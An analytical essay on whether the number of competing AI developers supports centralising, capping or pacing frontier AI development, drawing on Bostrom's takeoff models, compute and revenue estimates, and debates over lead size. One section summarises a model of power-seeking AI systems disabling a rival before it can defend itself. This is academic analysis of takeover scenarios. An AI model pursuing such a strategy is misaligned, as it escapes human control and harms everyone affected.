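# How the number of competing AI developers bears on the case for centralised or capped development

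## The one-developer picture and the proposals built on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Eight developers are harder to govern than one, because a government has eight organisations to inspect, bargain with or take over, and each of them has seven rivals to worry about.

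Much early thinking about AI development assumed that a single dominant project would build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) well ahead of everybody else. This one-developer picture doesn't fit the present well. Several serious developers, meaning organisations with a realistic chance of building AGI first or soon after the first, now compete at the frontier, which consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. People have drawn very different lessons from this mismatch. Some lessons are predictions about what will happen and others are recommendations for what governments should do, and people often confuse the two.

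### Where the picture came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", one that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough people adopted and enforced on the rest. AI is one of several possible routes to a singleton, since an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up.

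In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let it dominate everyone else. This depends roughly on how long takeoff lasts and how large the project's lead is. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and the lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may ever be far enough ahead to dominate. For anything in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

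To gauge typical leads, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The second country trailed by very roughly 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Every gap is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six cases from a single rivalry are a small sample, and espionage helped the second country in some of them, but the comparison depends only on the order of magnitude.

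One project can also finish takeoff well ahead of another even when their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the follower. Each project's AI takes nine months to reach a crossover point, where its own contribution to its improvement starts to outweigh everyone else's, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower reaches the crossover in month 15, by which time the leader has had three months to disable it.

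Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, drives the last stretch. Bostrom gave a toy equation for this. Before the crossover, capability doubles every 18 months. After it, capability I grows at the rate dI/dt = (c + I) × I, where c is the constant effort from outside. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and just before month 18 the system is a thousand times more capable than it was at the crossover. If a second project follows the same path six months behind, the lead stays at six months but the gap in capability widens. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 26 percent more capable than the follower. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is at just under four times the crossover level. Bostrom meant the equation only as an illustration, and it would stop holding at some point because of physical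 limits.

The equation also leaves out copying, which helps followers. They can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bostrom allowed for imitation in general and expected it to narrow gaps. But he warned that a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and that a leader that sees the risk of being copied can guard its work more closely.

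The original forecast therefore depended on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, but said he could not exclude a slow one. Retellings often omit this condition. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described the version he kept hearing from critics, in which Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, had imagined one AI from one project undergoing an intelligence explosion by itself. The critics found it very implausible that one project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage was possible even with gradual progress, though he later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake.

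The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already questioned the condition in 2014, in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He agreed that very fast change would give the leading developer a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. One of his reasons was that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it seize theirs.

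### Three claims that people run together

The claim that one lab will win may mean that one developer is ahead now, that one developer will reach transformative AI with a useful lead, or that the first developer to reach it can prevent others from doing so. Any of these can be true while another is false.

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch. Alder is four months ahead today, but Birch finds a better training method and both reach transformative AI in the same week, so Alder's lead is gone by the time it matters. Now suppose they are level today, but Alder finds the method and reaches transformative AI ten months before Birch. It spends those months curing diseases and making a great deal of money, but shutting Birch down would take two years, so Birch still arrives on schedule. The United States was in a somewhat similar position with the atomic bomb. It had the weapon four years before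 anyone else and perhaps had the means to stop the Soviet programme, but did not.

Finally, suppose Alder arrives one day before Birch. Alder needs three days to disable Birch's data centres, and Birch would need a week to secure them, so Alder wins outright with a lead that most people would call worthless. The lead was arguably useful, but only because of the state of Birch's defences, which a chart of who is ahead would not show.

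The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this last case into a small model, in a draft paper on whether the future will hold one superintelligence or many. The first system shuts out the second if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack time is how long the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3 (think of them as days), a single winner is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. Their subject is AI systems that seek power on their own account, so a company with shareholders and a legal department fits the model only loosely.

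The length of takeoff cancels out of the inequality because the model assumes that it is the same for both systems. This is consistent with Bostrom, who asks whether a second project will be in takeoff when the first one finishes, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first can act before the second has protected itself. Takeoff speed matters to both comparisons if a fast takeoff makes the leader so much more capable that its attack time shrinks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect the lag to shorten as more projects enter the field, which is one way the number of developers could matter even to someone who cares only about the very end of the race.

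### Forecasts, recommendations and the measures on offer

Expecting a single project does not mean wanting one, and Bostrom treated the two questions separately in 2005. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he listed considerations on both sides of whether that would be good. A singleton could put an end to arms races and other problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. A badly run state today loses people to emigration and ground to its competitors, and its citizens can look abroad for a better model. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other state to move to, compete with or learn from.

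Expecting a single AI project is different from wanting one. A person can expect one project and either welcome or dread it, or see several projects and wish there were one. Anyone who wants to merge the existing developers holds this last view, which already assumes that there are several, so the fact that many labs now compete is no objection to a merger. An advocate who also believes that one lab will win anyway must explain what merging would add, and the most likely answer is a say in who runs the winner.

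Recommendations can still depend on a forecast's assumptions. Bostrom's book also recommended international collaboration and a "common good principle" under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the reading group, agreed with much of this but pointed out that many of the proposals assume AI will be easy to improve once it gets going. He wrote that a highly secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog".

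The proposals now in circulation use four main instruments, and these do different things to the number of developers.

Centralisation reduces frontier development in a country, an alliance or the world to one project. It is the only one of the four proposals that sets the number of developers directly, but it does so only within its scope. If the US government merged every American lab, there would still be as many Chinese projects as before.

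A cap limits the capability, rate of progress or compute of every developer it covers. Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, and is often measured in operations. A cap doesn't directly limit the number of developers, but a fixed cap on capability might well increase the number at the frontier, because the leader has to stop at the limit while followers keep reaching it. Heavy compliance costs would tend to reduce that number.

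A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving frontier models. It need not force any developer out of the field. If every developer pauses, their ranking stays roughly the same, but if only the leader does, its lead shrinks over time.

Pacing means deliberately controlling when developers build AI above a given capability, without stopping all progress. It is compatible with any number of developers. A single project could decide to pace itself, though it might not. Several projects would need an agreement or an authority above them.

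None of these implies another. A merged project could go flat out, and a strict cap could cover twenty companies.

### How fear of one developer produced another

OpenAI exists partly because its founders believed a version of the one-developer picture and did not want that developer to be Google. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman had in mind a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December. Two months later Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and in April 2016 he wrote that no single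 company or person should control AI's power: "That is why we created OpenAI." Greg Brockman, another founder, argued that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

The founders soon came to have the same fear about each other. According to the account OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk, Brockman and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk in September 2017 that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that the structure he wanted gave him a path to one. Musk left the board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023, so the effort to prevent a monopoly had by then produced two new competitors to Google. Brockman's own plan, from July 2017, went from a research nonprofit to a for-profit company to a third stage, "Government project (when: ??)", so at least one founder thought OpenAI might end in something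 like centralisation.

These documents come from a lawsuit, and both sides had reasons to publish the ones that flattered them. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had once had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance"; OpenAI's lawyer replied that what Musk ultimately cared about was winning the race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). A jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The true motive hardly matters for the number of developers, since a founder who fears a monopoly and a founder who wants to win both add a company to the field.

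### Four views and three questions

Opinion about what to make of a crowded field divides roughly four ways.

- The presence of several rivals has refuted the old worry about one dominant project.
- Governments should merge the rivals into a single project, because a race between them is the greater danger.
- Several developers should remain, under regulation, so that nobody holds all the power.
- Whatever their number, all developers should face the same cap.

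Three questions divide these views.

- Could a leader still pull away from the rest?
- Do developers take more risks when they have more rivals?
- Can rivals keep to a limit that they share?

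## How many serious AI developers there are

There are three, five or about ten serious AI developers, depending on the criteria used. A serious developer is one with a realistic chance of building AGI first or soon after the first. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so people judge it by what an organisation says it is trying to build, how much compute it has, how much money it makes, and how far its best model trails the frontier.

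For most purposes, the field in late 2026 is probably best described as three leaders (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), two American followers with plenty of compute (Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI), and a group of Chinese developers that are some months behind and have far fewer chips. Whether the Chinese group counts depends on how long "soon after" is. Anyone planning for the two years after AGI has to include it, though someone who thinks a three-month lead settles everything can leave it out.

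### Who says they are building AGI

The oldest test of whether a developer is serious is whether it is trying to build AGI. In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, looked for every active AGI project and found 72 in 37 countries, ranging from DeepMind and OpenAI to small academic groups. Their survey was useful for showing who had this ambition, but it would be a poor guide to who might succeed, because any group can say it is working towards AGI.

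The vocabulary has also lost much of its meaning since then. In September 2026, on the day six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In federal usage, the term therefore now includes even simple chatbots.

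Aims may still matter for the Chinese developers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper favouring tighter chip export controls, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs "chasing the frontier". Anthropic competes with those labs, so it isn't a neutral source. But both descriptions can be true, since a government can feel no urgency about superintelligence while its companies compete for customers, and a company that competes hard enough may build AGI anyway.

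### Who has the compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures compute in H100-equivalents. For each type of chip, it divides the chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch mostly estimates this from electricity use and spending.

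*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 996,000 and SpaceXAI 615,000. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the order of the top two is very uncertain.

The number of serious developers depends on an arbitrary threshold. Five have at least half a million H100-equivalents, and three have at least a million. Meta falls 4,000 short of a million, which is well within the margin of error. Epoch calculates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Even the fifth-largest developer has more compute than any developer had in 2023.

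Epoch AI's estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers, but its ownership data give a rough ceiling on the compute they use. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or about a million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. If ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had pooled all those chips, they would have had about as much compute as Meta's lab alone. They can also rent chips abroad, and Anthropic accuses them of exploiting loopholes in the export controls, so they could be using more.

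A count of AI developers based on who owns computing power would include Oracle but leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most people would name first. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little because they rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

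Ownership of compute shows who else could become a serious AI developer if they chose to. Epoch AI estimated that the five labs it covered used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. More than 60 percent of the world's AI compute was therefore not used by those labs, and Microsoft and Amazon controlled much of it.

All these figures are a year old, which is a long time in AI development. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so Anthropic has probably closed some of the gap. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

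### How many equal firms that amounts to

Five developers of very different sizes are more concentrated than five equal ones. A standard measure of concentration in economics is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. If N firms are the same size, each has a share of 1/N, and the index is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. One divided by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated.

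On Epoch's central estimates the five shares are 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 percent, so the index is

0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.222,

and 1/0.222 is about 4.5. The five American developers are about as concentrated as four and a half equal ones. Pushing the estimates to the ends of their ranges moves the answer to between about 3.6 and 4.8. If five Chinese developers are added with 200,000 H100-equivalents each, which hands them every chip that Chinese companies own, the answer rises only to about 6, although there are now ten names on the list.

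If one developer dominated, this number would be close to one. If a project had 80 percent of the compute and four rivals had 5 percent each, the sum of their squared shares would be 0.65, equivalent to about one and a half equal-sized firms. The developers Epoch covers are far less concentrated than that.

The index treats all compute alike, which is an obvious weakness. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. A developer with fewer customers could put a larger share into research and be a more serious rival than its total compute suggests.

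### Who has the money

The count of serious AI developers is smallest when it is based on revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral, the Chinese labs and xAI before SpaceX bought it, had annual revenue below $1 billion when last measured (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic and OpenAI took 89 percent of the revenue in an analysis of 34 leading AI start-ups reported by The Decoder.

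The two leaders' revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the share it receives from the platform. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, though by how much is unclear.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is clearly coming to dominate the market. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent over the summer, and it returned to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute. OpenAI grew by nearly half in the same quarter, but its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion exceeded its revenue. Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue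 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Even so, a count of two is too low, because the richest developers don't depend on revenue from their models. The largest cloud and data-centre companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Google and Meta can pay for a frontier model with advertising revenue, and Microsoft and Amazon could do so with revenue from cloud computing and shopping. SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company in October 2026, driven by its AI business, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). But SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic and Google, so its AI profits are weak evidence of how well its own models are doing.

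The same distinction matters in China. On Epoch's figures, the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has the highest projected AI revenue among its peers, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI companies aim to serve businesses* (2026). The independent labs are much smaller. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Zhipu had annual revenue of $104.8 million and losses of $680 million, and that investors valued Moonshot at $10 billion in January 2026. OpenAI was raising money in November at 125 times Moonshot's valuation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

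### How far behind the followers are

The last test is the closest to what people care about and the hardest to do well. It usually involves taking a follower's best model, finding the date when the frontier reached the same level, and counting the months since.

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, put the lag for open-weight models at four months from January 2026 onwards, slightly wider than in October 2025. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the technology writer Ramez Naam put it at about three months, judging the best open-weight model of March 2026 nearly level with the best closed model of December 2025. The lag is larger in hacking. On the cyber version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which was 6 to 7 months behind.

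Chinese models and open-weight models may lag the frontier by different amounts. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, but Anthropic observes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If so, the best Chinese model may be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model. Anthropic estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. The gap is this small partly because of distillation, which works only while there is a more advanced model to copy.

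The published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower progresses as fast as the leader did. For example, if a Chinese lab is four months behind by Epoch's method but progresses half as fast as the leader did because it lacks chips, it will need eight months to reach the leader's current level.

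The table puts the tests side by side. Epoch's estimates of compute use cover only the first five developers.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Money | Led the field between autumn 2025 and April 2026, according to Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | $10bn revenue in Q3 2026 | Yes |
| Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55), DeepMind only | Parent owns about 25% of world AI compute | Yes |
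| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | $17bn revenue in Q3 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Funded by its parent's other business | No |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Under $1bn a year before SpaceX bought xAI | No |
| Microsoft | – | Takes 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 | No |
| Amazon | – | Takes a share of Anthropic's revenue | No |
| Mistral | – | Under $1bn a year | No |
| ByteDance | – | Highest AI revenue projection among Chinese peers | No |
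| Alibaba | – | Funded by its parent's other business | No |
| DeepSeek | – | Under $1bn a year | No |
| Moonshot | – | Under $1bn a year; valued at $10bn in January 2026 | No |
| Zhipu | – | $105m annual revenue, $680m loss | No |

### How often the top place changes hands

Naam counted 14 changes in which model had the best benchmark scores in the 12 months to about March 2026, or one every 26 days on average. The leading models came from four companies. Four of the changes fell within four weeks in November and December 2025.

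Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes a slower version of the same pattern, but mixes capability with business success. OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025. Google then became the company to beat, Anthropic took its place by spring with its coding tool, and in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 immediately joined the top group on key benchmarks. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had regained momentum by November with new models and lower prices.

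The leader changes much less often on other measures. The lead in quarterly revenue has changed once, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 after several years of faster growth.

Frequent changes at the top of a leaderboard are weaker evidence of overtaking than they seem, because staggered release dates can also produce them. If two labs improve at the same speed and each releases a model every two months, a month apart, every release beats the other lab's last one. The top place then changes 12 times a year, although neither lab is ever ahead in what it can build. Naam's 14 changes therefore show that several companies are close together, but not that a company that has fallen far behind can catch up.

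### What the counts leave out

Leaderboards rank models that somebody outside the company can test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. A ranking of the models then on general sale would have left it out. If leaders hold back their best work for longer than followers do, the published lags between them are too short, and outsiders have no good way to check whether they do.

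Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach 100 percent. Suppose one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 95. The standard error of the difference is nearly three points, so the two-point gap could easily be luck, and so could a change in which model ranks first. The second model might also be much worse at problems harder than any in the test. Rendall and his co-authors argue more broadly that assessments of AI capability are imprecise and often inaccurate.

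The developers are also not fully separate from one another. OpenAI rents computers from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, plus more than $160 billion for TPU chips from Broadcom, according to Parekh. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams 2026) reports that SpaceXAI also supplies Anthropic. By the amended November filing, Anthropic's total commitments had reached about $895 billion, most of it for compute, compared with $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

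Google competes with Anthropic, has invested in it, and supplies it with chips and data centres. They are still separate developers, since they train different models and take customers from each other. But because developers share suppliers, a government that wanted to slow several of them at once could start with a handful of chip makers and cloud owners, and a single supplier could hurt several developers by cutting them off.

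### Why there aren't more developers, or fewer

The economics of frontier AI favour a very small number of developers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) sets out the reasons. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but running it for one more customer costs very little, so the average cost falls as the number of customers grows. If training costs F and each unit of use costs c, one company can supply Q units for F + cQ. Two companies that each train a model must spend 2F + cQ to supply the same amount. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two.

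Vipra and Korinek added that talent, data and chips are scarce, that early entrants have an advantage, and that one company can build several models more cheaply than several companies can. They were partly answering a leaked memo by a Google engineer, which claimed in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had any real protection from new entrants. They thought the claim was wrong at the frontier, where they expected one or a few producers. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where older methods are cheap and open models are plentiful.

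A few companies make frontier models, and many more compete behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 Chinese companies made six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, including the top five. Those rankings partly reflect low prices, so they are better evidence of competition than of capability.

A rough calculation suggests why the frontier has not narrowed to one developer. Suppose customers pay developers M a year beyond the cost of serving them, and each frontier developer has to spend F a year on research to stay in the race. The market can then support at most M/F developers. If M is $100 billion and F is $25 billion, the limit is four. A higher F lowers the limit only if M fails to keep up, and so far M has grown fast. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months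 of 2026, according to You and Bye. But if F quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, while M only triples, the market can support at most two developers after two years.

Investors can keep the number above M/F for as long as they are willing to cover losses, and so far they have been. Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570 percent from their offer price by April 2026 despite its losses, and OpenAI's investors are funding a company that spends twice what it earns. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an analysis suggesting that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The same collection shows that the large cloud companies are on course to be investing more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, which they can't do forever. Some investors also have reasons to want more than one developer to succeed. An investor in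 both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the bigger worry, and corporate buyers are avoiding long commitments so that they can switch.

Cheaper methods and open weights bring in new developers, mostly behind the frontier. Zhipu's revenue and losses imply that it spent about $800 million in a year. According to Epoch AI's summary, Anthropic projected $4.5 billion of revenue and $5.2 billion of losses before interest, tax and depreciation for 2025, which implies nearly $10 billion of spending. Yet Zhipu, with roughly a twelfth of that budget, is now 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. Cursor, an American start-up, skipped the most expensive step by building its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi. This adds a company to the market, but Cursor is hardly a serious developer, because it depends on somebody else to keep publishing strong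 models. If Chinese labs do stop releasing their best weights, entering the market this way will become harder.

Reaching the current frontier keeps getting more expensive, even though matching last year's frontier gets cheaper. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Caixin Global (2025) reported that several of the Chinese start-ups known as the "AI Tigers" had stopped developing their own foundation models as costs rose.

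Mergers have removed fewer competitors than costs have. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, but this left the number of companies unchanged. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, a struggling competitor in the revenue table, gave it a wealthy parent and may well have kept it competing. Attrition is easier to see in Vipra and Korinek's 2023 list of leading language-model labs. It named OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Hugging Face and Cohere, and left out DeepMind because Google owned it outright. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are among the five developers that Epoch now ranks highest for compute.

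## The view that competition has refuted the one-developer picture

Some influential people think the early writers on AI risk were wrong because today's leading developers are so closely matched. David Sacks made the best-known case for this in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*.

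Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints a post by Sacks, who wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and soon become a superintelligence. He instead saw that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that five American companies kept overtaking each other, "which shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". The models were also specialising, some in coding and others in mathematics. Sacks therefore expected a balance of power, and he welcomed it. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of state and corporate power, and that having several strong companies would make such an alliance harder.

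Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog, agreed with him. Cowen liked GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the extreme scenarios for AI, including the utopian ones.

Naam added a reason to expect the field to stay close. He sees no equivalent for AI labs of the effect that pushes social networks and operating systems towards monopoly, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. In March 2026 he wrote that no AI company had shown it could turn a lead in capability, market share or usage into faster progress. He also doubts that recursive self-improvement will run away.

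Hamish Low argued in *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) that a leading lab must keep raising money and renting computers, so its investors and suppliers have a say in what it does. He pointed to OpenAI's boardroom crisis, in which Sam Altman prevailed over his board only because Microsoft backed him. Low also thought that powerful AI would be harder to sell than it looks, because rivals push prices down and customers need other companies to fit the models into their work. A lab short of revenue has to serve customers with chips it would rather use for research.

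Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. If one developer were going to pull away, its lead would already be growing, because a better model would help it build the next one faster.
2. No developer's lead is growing.
3. A developer that did get ahead would still depend on investors, suppliers and customers, and they would hold it back.
4. Therefore no single developer will dominate.

Premise 2 was a fair description of the field when Sacks wrote. Premise 1 is much weaker, and most of the disagreement is about it.

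### What a close field is evidence of

In Bostrom's own toy model, the field stays close for most of the race. Up to the crossover in his example, the leader is only about 26 percent more capable than the follower, so a leaderboard would show two similar models. The enormous gap opens only after the crossover.

So the observation that nobody is far ahead fits both forecasts. Suppose someone gives even odds to "one developer will pull away" and "nobody will", and thinks a close field in 2025 had an 80 percent chance under the first forecast and a 90 percent chance under the second. Seeing the close field should raise their confidence in "nobody will" from 50 percent to about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but Sacks's observation should cause a big update only for someone who believes a future winner would probably have stood out by 2025.

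Some of the people Sacks was criticising did believe something like that. Beren, who has blogged about whether the future will hold one dominant AI or many, notes that Yudkowsky's classic account had an AI doubling its ability in seconds or hours. That account assumed an AI would think at roughly the speed of a computer's processor. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per second, which is millions of times slower, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. The past few years provide pretty good evidence against a takeoff that lasts an afternoon, but much weaker evidence against one that lasts a year.

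Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. People who cite him as having refuted the old worry tend to leave out these caveats.

### How a steady lead can hide a growing gap

Published comparisons usually give a lead in months. Whether three months is a lot depends on how fast everyone is moving. If capability multiplies by G each year and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader's advantage is

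G^(L/12).

For a three-month lead the exponent is a quarter, so the advantage is the fourth root of yearly growth.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead | The same lead, in months of progress at the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3 |
| 100 times | 1.8 months | 3.2 times | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 months | 5.6 times | 9 |

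What grows here is best thought of as effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on how quickly AI is improving, put its growth at about tenfold a year. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow tenfold every six months, or a hundredfold a year, and if progress were three times as fast, it would grow a thousandfold a year.

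The follower is three months behind in every row. But if both companies speed up from the first row's pace to the last row's, the leader ends up with an advantage that would have taken nine months to build at the original pace. The ratio between them grows while the pace is increasing and levels off once the pace is steady. A chart of only the lag in months would be flat throughout.

The gap grows much faster if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and improves a hundredfold over the next year while the follower improves tenfold. The leader's advantage grows from 1.8 times to about 18 times. The follower would then need 15 months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level, but the usual backward-looking method would give a lag of only seven and a half months.

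Beren similarly says that an AI can pull away only if the time it takes to double its capability by improving itself is much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. A three-month lead amounts to less than one doubling at a tenfold pace and about two and a half at a thousandfold pace, which is a larger advantage but not an overwhelming one.

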